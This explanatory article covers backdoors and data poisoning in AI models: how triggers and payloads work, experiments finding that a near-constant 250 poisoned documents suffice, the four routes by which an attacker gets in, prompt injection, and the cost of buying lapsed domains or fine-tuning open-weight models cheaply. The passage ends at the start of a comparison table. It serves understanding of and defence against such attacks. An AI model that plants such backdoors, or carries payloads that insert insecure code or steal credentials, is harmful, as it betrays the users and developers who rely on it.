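# What AI backdoors cost to plant and why they stay unnoticed

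## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden rule that makes the model do something an attacker chose in advance when a particular feature appears in the input. The model behaves normally on almost every input. Security researchers call the feature the trigger and the resulting behaviour the payload. The trigger can be a phrase, a file path or a date, and the payload can range from harmless gibberish to something damaging, such as insecure code.

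The rule is stored in the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that turns those numbers into answers. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the model's output with an enormous number of examples, adjusting the numbers each time to shrink the gap. A rule learned this way has no line of text that an engineer could find and delete.

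*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge mass of internet material of uneven quality. Post-training then turns this model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on a smaller set of good answers. People also compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. Every stage uses data from outside, often from people the developer has never met.

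Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a harmless backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, halfway through its pretraining and resumed training on ordinary text mixed with altered examples that tied the trigger to the switch. The altered examples taught the model to produce German after the trigger, while the ordinary text preserved its normal behaviour on everything else. Once training ends, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more to the model. The team chose this payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many others, such as compliance with harmful requests, often become measurable only after further fine-tuning.

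In August 2017, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that whoever trains an image classifier for somebody else can hide a backdoor in it. That December, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could do this with much less access. The attacker knew neither the model nor its training data and only added some altered samples to that data, a method called data poisoning. The resulting face-recognition system identified anyone wearing a certain pair of reading glasses as a person the attacker had chosen. Both papers borrowed the word "backdoor" from conventional software, where it means code that lets its author in with a secret password.

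### The attacker's two aims, as numbers

An attacker wants the payload to appear reliably when the trigger is present and nobody to notice anything when it is absent. The attack success rate is the standard measure of the first aim. Chen and colleagues define it as the probability Pr(f(x) = y), where f is the trained model, x is an input that carries the trigger and y is the output the attacker wants. They give 90% as an example of a high rate. For the German backdoor, the rate is the share of outputs that switch language when the trigger is present.

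The second aim is unchanged clean accuracy, meaning performance on inputs without the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' account, the customer accepts the finished model only if its accuracy on a held-back set of test images reaches some threshold. The attacker must make the backdoored model meet that threshold without ever having had those images. Souly and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. The two measures are not interchangeable, because a model that had become worse at arithmetic could still score perfectly on the second.

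They also report a third number, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains something similar to the trigger but not identical. A high value means the backdoor is precise. Not all backdoors are precise, because Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often set off the payload too. Some models therefore misbehave without the full trigger, even though the attacker intended them to misbehave only when it is present.

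The two aims hardly conflict, because they concern different inputs. Tests that don't include the trigger can't reveal what it does. If the trigger appears in one input out of a million and sets off the payload every time, average performance falls by at most one part in a million. The documentation of TrojAI, a US government research programme on these attacks, notes that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it will go off during testing, and that it is most useful when the attacker can supply it at will. Cruder poisoning, meant only to ruin a model, lowers its accuracy on all kinds of input, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that standard performance metrics usually reveal it.

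### Why one network can learn both behaviours

Gu and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with two networks side by side. One does the ordinary job, such as reading traffic signs, and the other only checks for the trigger. A final layer outputs the first network's answer unless the second detects the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's answer. An attacker usually cannot add a second network because the customer has fixed the design. But a large network has enough capacity to do both jobs with one set of weights, and an attacker can find such weights by training on a mixture of clean and altered examples.

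The first test used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across all 90 ways of having one digit misread as another, the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, it gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

Traffic signs were harder, because the camera captures them at different sizes and angles. When a stop sign carried a sticker-sized trigger, the three backdoored models classified it as a speed-limit sign in 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of cases. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor. An attacker wants clean accuracy to stay unchanged, but these early models did not always achieve that. In the second model, accuracy on real speed-limit signs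 fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately would probably have questioned.

The researchers could also locate the rule inside the traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer became active only when the trigger was present. As Gu and colleagues point out, neural networks normally work by picking out properties of an input and treating inputs with those properties differently. A chatbot that answers French questions in French has learned the same general kind of conditional rule as a network with a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite a stronger theoretical result that, without extra assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

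The German backdoor shows the same pattern in a language model, which is a very different system from a three-class sign classifier. Right after the poisoning, Souly and colleagues measured a nearly perfect attack success rate, and neither clean accuracy nor near-trigger accuracy dropped.

### Four routes in

At a minimum, an attacker needs only the ability to put text on the public web. Developers scrape pretraining data from a wide range of sites, so the attacker needs no account with the developer and no knowledge of the model, only pages that the scrapers will collect. Souly and colleagues, relying on earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others, treat this as practical. Vassilev and colleagues describe one weak point. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to users, so someone who buys one of the listed domains can change what later users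 receive. A published checksum for each page closes this gap if downloaders verify it. A filter may discard the attacker's pages, and the attacker can't control when the model trains on them or what post-training does afterwards.

Fine-tuning data comes from a smaller group of people. Developers hire contractors to write good answers and collect ratings from many participants, so an attacker using this route has to be one of those people or corrupt one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published attacks on fine-tuning assume an attacker in this position, who can add samples but cannot change the weights. It is uncertain how realistic this assumption is, and Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this route less than that of web poisoning. The attacker may also be a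 customer of a paid service that fine-tunes a model on data the customer uploads. In that case, the tuned copy endangers other people only if the customer passes it on or builds it into something those people use.

The third route starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The attacker trains a backdoor into a copy and offers the copy to the public. The attacker needs no access to the original developer and has full control over training, including the data, the learning settings and even individual weights, which can be set by hand. The harder part is getting someone to choose this copy over the genuine one. Li and colleagues point out that the attacker can also offer a backdoored adapter instead of a whole model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that users share and merge into a larger model to give it a new skill.

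People who download a model often retrain it for their own purposes. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this by retraining a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on clean images of Swedish ones. The new model was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. Customers who outsource training face much the same risk as those who download a model, because in both cases a stranger has had access to the weights. According to TrojAI, somebody can also tamper with a clean model while a vendor stores it or sends it to the user.

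The last possible attacker is an insider at the developer, who may be able to reach the training data, the training process or the weights. Chen and colleagues describe a company whose doors open by face recognition, and an employee who adds between a few and a few dozen photographs to the training set. An insider with wider access could also check before release that the backdoor works, which the web attacker cannot do. The developer can trace an insider's changes if it keeps records of them. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications, recommends version control for datasets so that manipulation shows up as a recorded change.

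### Malicious files and prompt injection

People often confuse two other attacks with backdoors in the weights. The first is malicious code hidden in a model file. Some file formats for models can contain program instructions as well as numbers, and the instructions run as soon as somebody loads the file, regardless of anything the model has learned. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a security company's report from February 2024, uses "backdoor" in this sense. Its researchers found a file on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that gave a remote party control of any computer that loaded it. They counted about 100 model files with harmful payloads, although they judged that most "malicious" payloads on the site were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that code would run.

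A case from May 2026 had even less to do with weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and included a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The site showed more than 200,000 downloads, which HiddenLayer called "likely artificially inflated" in the first version of its report. This kind of attacker needs only a convincing copy and a script, without a training run or poisoned data.

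Defenders can also look for such code with tools they already have. Microsoft names malware scanning as a first line of defence against it, but treats a backdoor in the weights as a separate problem because it involves no malicious code. Hugging Face has developed a file format, safetensors, that stores a model's numbers without executable instructions. This stops the kind of attack JFrog reported, but not a weight backdoor, which consists only of numbers.

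Prompt injection is also confused with backdoors, but it doesn't change the model. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will process. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on a model in use, and the attacker needs control over something the model will read. Li and colleagues leave prompt-only attacks out of their survey because these attacks don't change the model's weights. OWASP gives prompt injection its own entry but blurs the distinction by including an attacker "using prompt injection techniques" in one of the example scenarios in its poisoning entry.

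The distinction between prompt injection and a backdoor matters to defenders because an injected instruction has to be in the input every time. It may be where no human reader would look, but the operator can still log and search the text. An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training, so the input needs to contain only the trigger, which may look like any other phrase or date. An attack can also combine the two, since a document that an AI agent opens can deliver a trigger as easily as an instruction. If the document contains only the trigger, someone who searches it for suspicious commands will find none.

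## How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

Researchers have usually measured the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most work on backdoor attacks and defences has dealt with shares of 5% or less, because an outsider can influence only a small part of the data a developer collects. Pretraining research assumed even smaller shares. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data.

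If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. A common rule, "Chinchilla-optimal" training, uses about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. Under this rule, a model with 600 million weights trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion weights trains on 260 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to supply 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one.

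### 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published a direct test of this assumption. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, placing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each model trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, which grows with model size, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of a larger model's data.

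In these 12 set-ups, the larger models also trained on more data, so an effect of one could have hidden an effect of the other. To separate the two effects, the team added 12 set-ups in which the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models trained on half or twice the usual amount of text. They ran every set-up three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models with training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

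The payload was gibberish, and the team detected it through perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Random tokens score far higher than fluent prose. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and calculated how much the trigger raised the perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had noticeably degraded by then. The rise measures how garbled the output is on average, not how often the payload appears, so it is not an attack success rate.

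The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500, with the trigger raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts that show some variation between models. With 250 documents, the rise was about 240 in the smallest model and between 400 and 500 in the two largest. The smallest model also acquired the backdoor last, about three quarters of the way through training. With 500 documents, the four models' curves nearly coincide and end between about 355 and 460. Doubling the number of poisoned documents made the result more uniform across sizes but did not make the largest models' output more garbled.

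The extra runs on half and twice the data are the clearest evidence against the older assumption, because they change only the amount of clean text, not the model. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity climbed after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the training set held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. These runs cover only a fourfold range of data, however. The headline result covers a more than twentyfold range, but the model changes as well.

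The experiment does not show that 250 poisoned documents is the minimum, because the team did not test any number between 100 and 250. In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the true threshold for those models may be not far above 100.

### What 250 documents amount to

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training set, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's training set.

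An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the training data would have to write about 7,100 documents of this length for the small model and about 155,000 for the large one. At least for this payload, the older assumption was therefore too high by a factor of about 29 for the small model and 620 for the large one, and this factor grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

### Batches and gradient steps

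Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues used the German backdoor in half-trained Pythia to test other mixtures of clean and poisoned text. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. At the lowest share, the model trained on roughly 50 times as much clean text as at the highest to reach the same number of poisoned examples. When the team plotted attack success against the number of poisoned examples, the results for different shares still overlapped.

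They also found an exception when poisoned examples filled a large part of a batch, the group of examples that the training algorithm processes before it adjusts the weights once. The model then needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. The team hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps, the weight adjustments that follow each batch, on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples contribute to one step if they are all in the same batch, but to a hundred steps if they are spread over a hundred batches, with each step starting from weights that the earlier ones have already shifted.

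The hypothesis would also help explain why the clean text between poisoned examples matters so little. Training on a batch without the trigger should do little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. In another test, the team took Pythia at three points in its pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained it on batches that consisted entirely of poison. At all three points, the attack success rate was high after only four steps, or about 4,100 poisoned examples. The team's other runs also needed slightly fewer steps when more of each batch was poisoned, so neither the number of steps nor the share of poison needed is fixed. The team leaves the mechanism to future work.

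*Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that doubling the clean data neutralised a fine-tuning attack when each training step averaged over the whole dataset, but not when training used ordinary small batches.

### Counts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each combination five times. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

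The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and found the same pattern, but the model needed more poisoned examples. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. A backdoor that switched the model's answers to German took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

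The team fitted a formula to these German results. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the attack success rate is approximately

(2/n)^(0.9^β).

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the rate is 2/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, and as the exponent approaches zero, the rate approaches 100%. Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds about five. Only the shape of the curve deserves much trust, because the formula reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the actual runs needed. The team also warns that many other formulas would fit the same data. The corresponding fit for Pythia does not depend on n.

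The developer's settings mattered more than the clean data. The learning rate controls the size of each gradient step. When the team cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success in GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20 to 90. An outside attacker usually doesn't know this setting and would have to plant extra poisoned examples to allow for it.

Later fine-tuning studies support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but they disagree widely on how many are needed. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) studied another backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests. They found a sharp threshold at about 50 poisoned examples across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

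*SilentCall* (2026) studies a harder payload, a hidden tool call, in which an AI agent uses outside software without the user noticing. It covers 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights, and counts a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate is at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even where poison made up nearly half of the dataset. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

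The number of poisoned examples needed therefore seems to stay roughly constant for a given payload and training method, and to change when either changes. Neither 250 nor 50 applies to backdoors in general.

### When clean data does matter

Most of these experiments mixed the clean and poisoned examples at random. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama with all the poison at the end, and clean data then offered some protection. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not after thousands of harmless ones, and the model needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 harmless ones than after 1,000. The team has no good explanation for this. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Pythia test, where the amount of earlier clean text made no difference. Random mixing is probably closer to what a web attacker would get.

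Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. They instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a trigger. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts without the trigger. The resulting model answered 72% of triggered questions in German and kept to English on the rest.

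In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to either one, and it favours the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger, which rules the task out. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of this, in which the share of the German habit that passes to the new model is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

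Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists a link with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With only 50 poisoned examples, L drops back to 0.03 however much clean data there is.

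The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared with about 500 or more. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect in this experiment.

Adding clean data weakened this backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. That can't be a general rule, because Souly and colleagues obtained a working backdoor with 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, which left almost every batch without poison. The difference may be that their documents showed the payload openly, whereas a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and did not test pretraining. Their result seriously qualifies the claim that clean data makes no difference, but it gives defenders no reason to hope that more clean data will dilute the poison.

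The share of poisoned data does predict general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of pretraining data and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They did not test backdoors. But if the pattern extends to much smaller shares, a fixed number of poisoned documents would do less damage to average performance as the training set grows, while the backdoor would still work.

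### Do larger models learn from fewer examples?

Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, as earlier research on ordinary training had found. If the two effects roughly cancel, the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. If clean text hardly dilutes the poison, larger models should need fewer documents. The backdoor appeared earlier in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, which hints at this, but the differences are small.

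*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that backdoors planted during fine-tuning worked more often in larger models. The models write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Average attack success rose from 78.63% in a model with 0.5 billion weights to 94.23% in one with 14 billion. The paper attributes this to the larger models' greater capacity to memorise the backdoor pattern.

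Poison without a trigger can have a more lasting effect on smaller models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) made models prefer one named entity over another by adding text in the style of public online discussion to their pretraining data. After pretraining, the effect was about equally strong at every model size. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This shows that a larger model isn't always the easier target once post-training begins. It doesn't contradict the 250-document result, because these models are tiny and a general preference is not a backdoor.

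### From gibberish to a useful payload

The October 2025 result covers only simple payloads, gibberish and a change of language, which are easy to learn and measure. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass a model's safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 pretrained models through a realistic post-training process, train any model above 13 billion weights, or use more than 40 tokens per weight. They conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up, because the attacker's task stays the same while the pool of web text grows, but this is still an extrapolation for the largest commercial models.

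In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that an attacker could use, which makes an agent run the attacker's command on the user's computer. In their main experiments they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents.

The team chose 0.1% of the training data in advance as the most an attacker could poison, and did not search systematically for the smallest amount that works. They tried smaller amounts in a few additional runs, scored by Pass@32, a looser measure that counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload. In a model with 4 billion weights, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced success from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, 50,000 documents made up only 0.025% of the smaller training set but gave 20.8% success,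 compared with an average of 4.0% for models of the same size at the full 0.1%.

With 250 documents, the payload never appeared at any model size. This is a poor test of the 2025 result, because Hu and colleagues' documents work out to about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them hold 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. Their 2,500-document run, with about 500,000 tokens, is the closer match. It produced the agent's payload on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each, whereas a similar amount of poison had reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study.

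The gap may mean the payload is harder to learn. It may also come from post-training, which these agents had gone through and the gibberish models had not.

The low-dose runs don't establish whether this payload needs a constant number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. The same 50,000 documents gave 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on a dataset matched to its size. Each result comes from a single run, and even at the full dose, results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Hu and colleagues say they lacked the computing power for more runs, since pretraining a single 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors.

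## What else does an attacker have to pay for?

Writing the poisoned text is often the easiest part of an attack. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor hold about as much text as three or four novels, which a computer can generate. The attacker also has to gain access to the training data or the weights, insert the poison and make the payload work. After that, the intended victim has to adopt the model, and the trigger has to appear while the victim is using it. The attacker has to avoid exposure throughout.

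Designing a payload is mostly a one-time cost, although the attacker has to test it again on every new base model. Access can be a one-time cost too. An account on a model-sharing site usually costs nothing to keep, but a domain name has to be paid for every year. Poison in a dataset stays in every copy of it, but a developer who collects fresh text for the next model will pick it up again only if the poisoned pages are still online.

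An attacker has to get users to adopt a backdoored model again whenever they move on to newer models. If the trigger is a date, the attacker only has to wait for it, but if it is a secret phrase, the attacker has to get it into the victim's input every time. The attack also becomes harder to hide the longer it lasts, since each use of the payload gives investigators another chance to notice it.

### Sixty dollars for a share of an image dataset

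Most research on poisoning assumes the attacker can already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of that access. It looks at ten image datasets that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses, and prices the listed domains that had lapsed and were for sale. At July 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01% of the images in any one of these datasets cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 41,000 images at about a seventh of a cent each a year.

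An attacker could generally buy control of a larger share of an older dataset because more of its domains had lapsed. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a small collection of celebrity faces from 2014. But when COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some owners had let their domains lapse in that time.

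Buying the domains helps an attacker only if people still download the images. To check, the team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and made few unrelated requests. By this strict standard, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months. No one can tell from the logs how many of those downloads led to a model that anyone used.

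The team also simulated an attack on its own copy of LAION-400M. It replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on the result misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get an image labelled as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each attack changed the model's answer for one picture, whereas a backdoor's trigger works on many inputs. The $60 therefore pays for access to the data, not for a working backdoor.

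After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But the paper's May 2024 revision lists three datasets that came out after its first version and still had no hashes. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.01% of each. The $60 figure is best read as a 2023 price for lists without hashes.

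It doesn't apply directly to the text that language models learn from. Much of that text comes from sources such as Wikipedia, which an attacker can edit without buying anything. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a malicious edit stays in a snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Using 18 months of edit records, the team estimated that an attacker could have placed edits in the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages it examined was 8.2%. The team made no edits itself, and it expects that limits on editing and bans on offending addresses would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Such an attacker would spend little money on access, but would need time and would lose accounts.

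### Under $100 for an altered model

An attacker who starts from an open-weight model doesn't need access to anyone else's data. Press reports in July 2026 described an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends, which relied on a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as calling the result "a proper backdoor."

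The Digital Trends account gives no attack success rate or clean accuracy, and it does not describe a trigger. A model that wrote the same flaw for everyone would be dangerous, but it would not have a backdoor in the usual sense, and ordinary code review would be more likely to catch it. Ten examples is also far fewer than the roughly 50 to 750 that other researchers' fine-tuning experiments needed for other payloads. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because someone who controls the whole training run can choose settings that reduce the number needed.

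Other demonstrations also took little time or money. *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (Schneier, 2025) describes a developer who spent a weekend training "BadSeek", a model that inserts backdoors into some of the code it writes. slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 to alter a model with 7 billion weights. The model worked normally inside a coding agent until a trigger phrase made it steal login credentials. slabb's account is second-hand, and security companies have a commercial interest in such results, but the price is consistent with Paxton-Fear's.

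Altering a model is cheap because its original developer has already paid for pretraining. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* describes the same saving for image generators. Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a downloaded model to produce a picture of a cat when the input contained blue eyeglasses. They didn't need the model's training data. In their scenario, an attacker then posts the altered copy on a different model-sharing site from the original.

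Even fine-tuning isn't always necessary. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Microsoft team planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. Making such edits requires permission to change the stored weights.

### Costs outside the quoted prices

These prices cover only the steps up to controlling some data or having an altered model. An attacker who publishes poisoned pages on the web must also get them past filtering and deduplication, where developers discard text that looks like spam and remove near-copies of the same document. The 250-document experiment added poisoned documents directly to the training data, so its count doesn't include any that these steps would remove. If a share k of the attacker's pages gets through, the attacker has to publish 250/k pages, or 2,500 if k is 10%.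 The attacker usually doesn't know k, and pages that resemble one another may all be removed together.

The attacker doesn't know the training recipe either, and the learning rate alone can change the number of poisoned examples needed more than fourfold. Later training adds uncertainty too. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that whether further training removed a backdoor depended on the model and on the optimizer used to plant it (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes). Some of these effects were the opposite of those in an earlier study. An attacker can add more poisoned examples to allow for this uncertainty, but that makes discovery more likely.

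If the backdoor is meant to activate only after a customer adapts the model, the attacker also has to guess how the customer will adapt it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes a test in which a bad guess made the model perform so poorly at its intended task that a customer would have noticed.

A web attacker may then wait a long time. Collection alone took nearly a year for COYO-700M, and a developer still has to train a model on such data, turn it into a product and release it. Meanwhile, the attacker keeps paying for any domains. The delay can also make a payload useless, for example if it depends on a website or software that has since changed.

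During this wait, the attacker can't test the backdoor on the real target. They could rehearse on another model, but pretraining is expensive. Hu and colleagues' run for one model with 4 billion weights took 1,728 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $5,200 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. One such rehearsal would cost more than fifty times as much as Paxton-Fear's whole experiment. It would also be a weak guide to the real attack, since results for such a payload vary widely between runs.

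An attacker who alters an open-weight model can test it as often as they like before publishing it, but then has to persuade people to use it instead of the original, which is usually free. A high download count doesn't prove that anyone important has chosen the altered copy. The count may be inflated, as it probably was for the fake OpenAI repository, and some real downloads come from students and researchers who try a model once and delete it.

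A narrow trigger can help an attacker reach a particular group within a large audience. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert malicious code only when working on a chosen codebase. Developers of that software then supply the trigger whenever they use the model on it, with no further effort by the attacker. But they still have to pick one of the altered models, and the test didn't measure how likely that is.

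Avoiding exposure takes extra work on every route. Domain purchases, for example, leave records. Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed since the dataset's release. In one dataset, they found one match, a domain whose new owner was a speculator serving advertisements. Investigators can run such a search years after the purchase, so an attacker who wants to stay anonymous needs payment methods and accounts that don't lead back to them, and has to keep those separate from anything else they do.

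The uncertain steps multiply the cost of success. Let C be the cost of one attempt, p₁ the chance that the poison reaches the model, p₂ the chance that the payload works in the finished system, p₃ the chance that the intended victim uses it, and p₄ the chance that the trigger then appears. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the average cost per success is

C / (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄).

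For an altered model, p₁ is 1 because the attacker inserts the backdoor directly. If the other three chances are 50% each, a $100 attempt costs $800 per success. If they are 10% each, it costs $100,000. These probabilities are invented, and none of the cheap demonstrations measured all three. The cost also depends on whom the attacker is targeting. One published model can reach thousands of people, so an attacker who will accept any victim pays far less than one who needs a particular bank or ministry to download it.

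### The four routes compared

In the table below, "measured" means that someone carried out the step or found its market price. "Estimated" means that the entry comes from a calculation or from reasoning about how the route works, and "unknown" means that the published experiments contain no usable figure for the cost.

| | Text or images on the web | Fine-tuning data | Altered open-weight model | Insider at the developer |
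|---|---|---|---|---|
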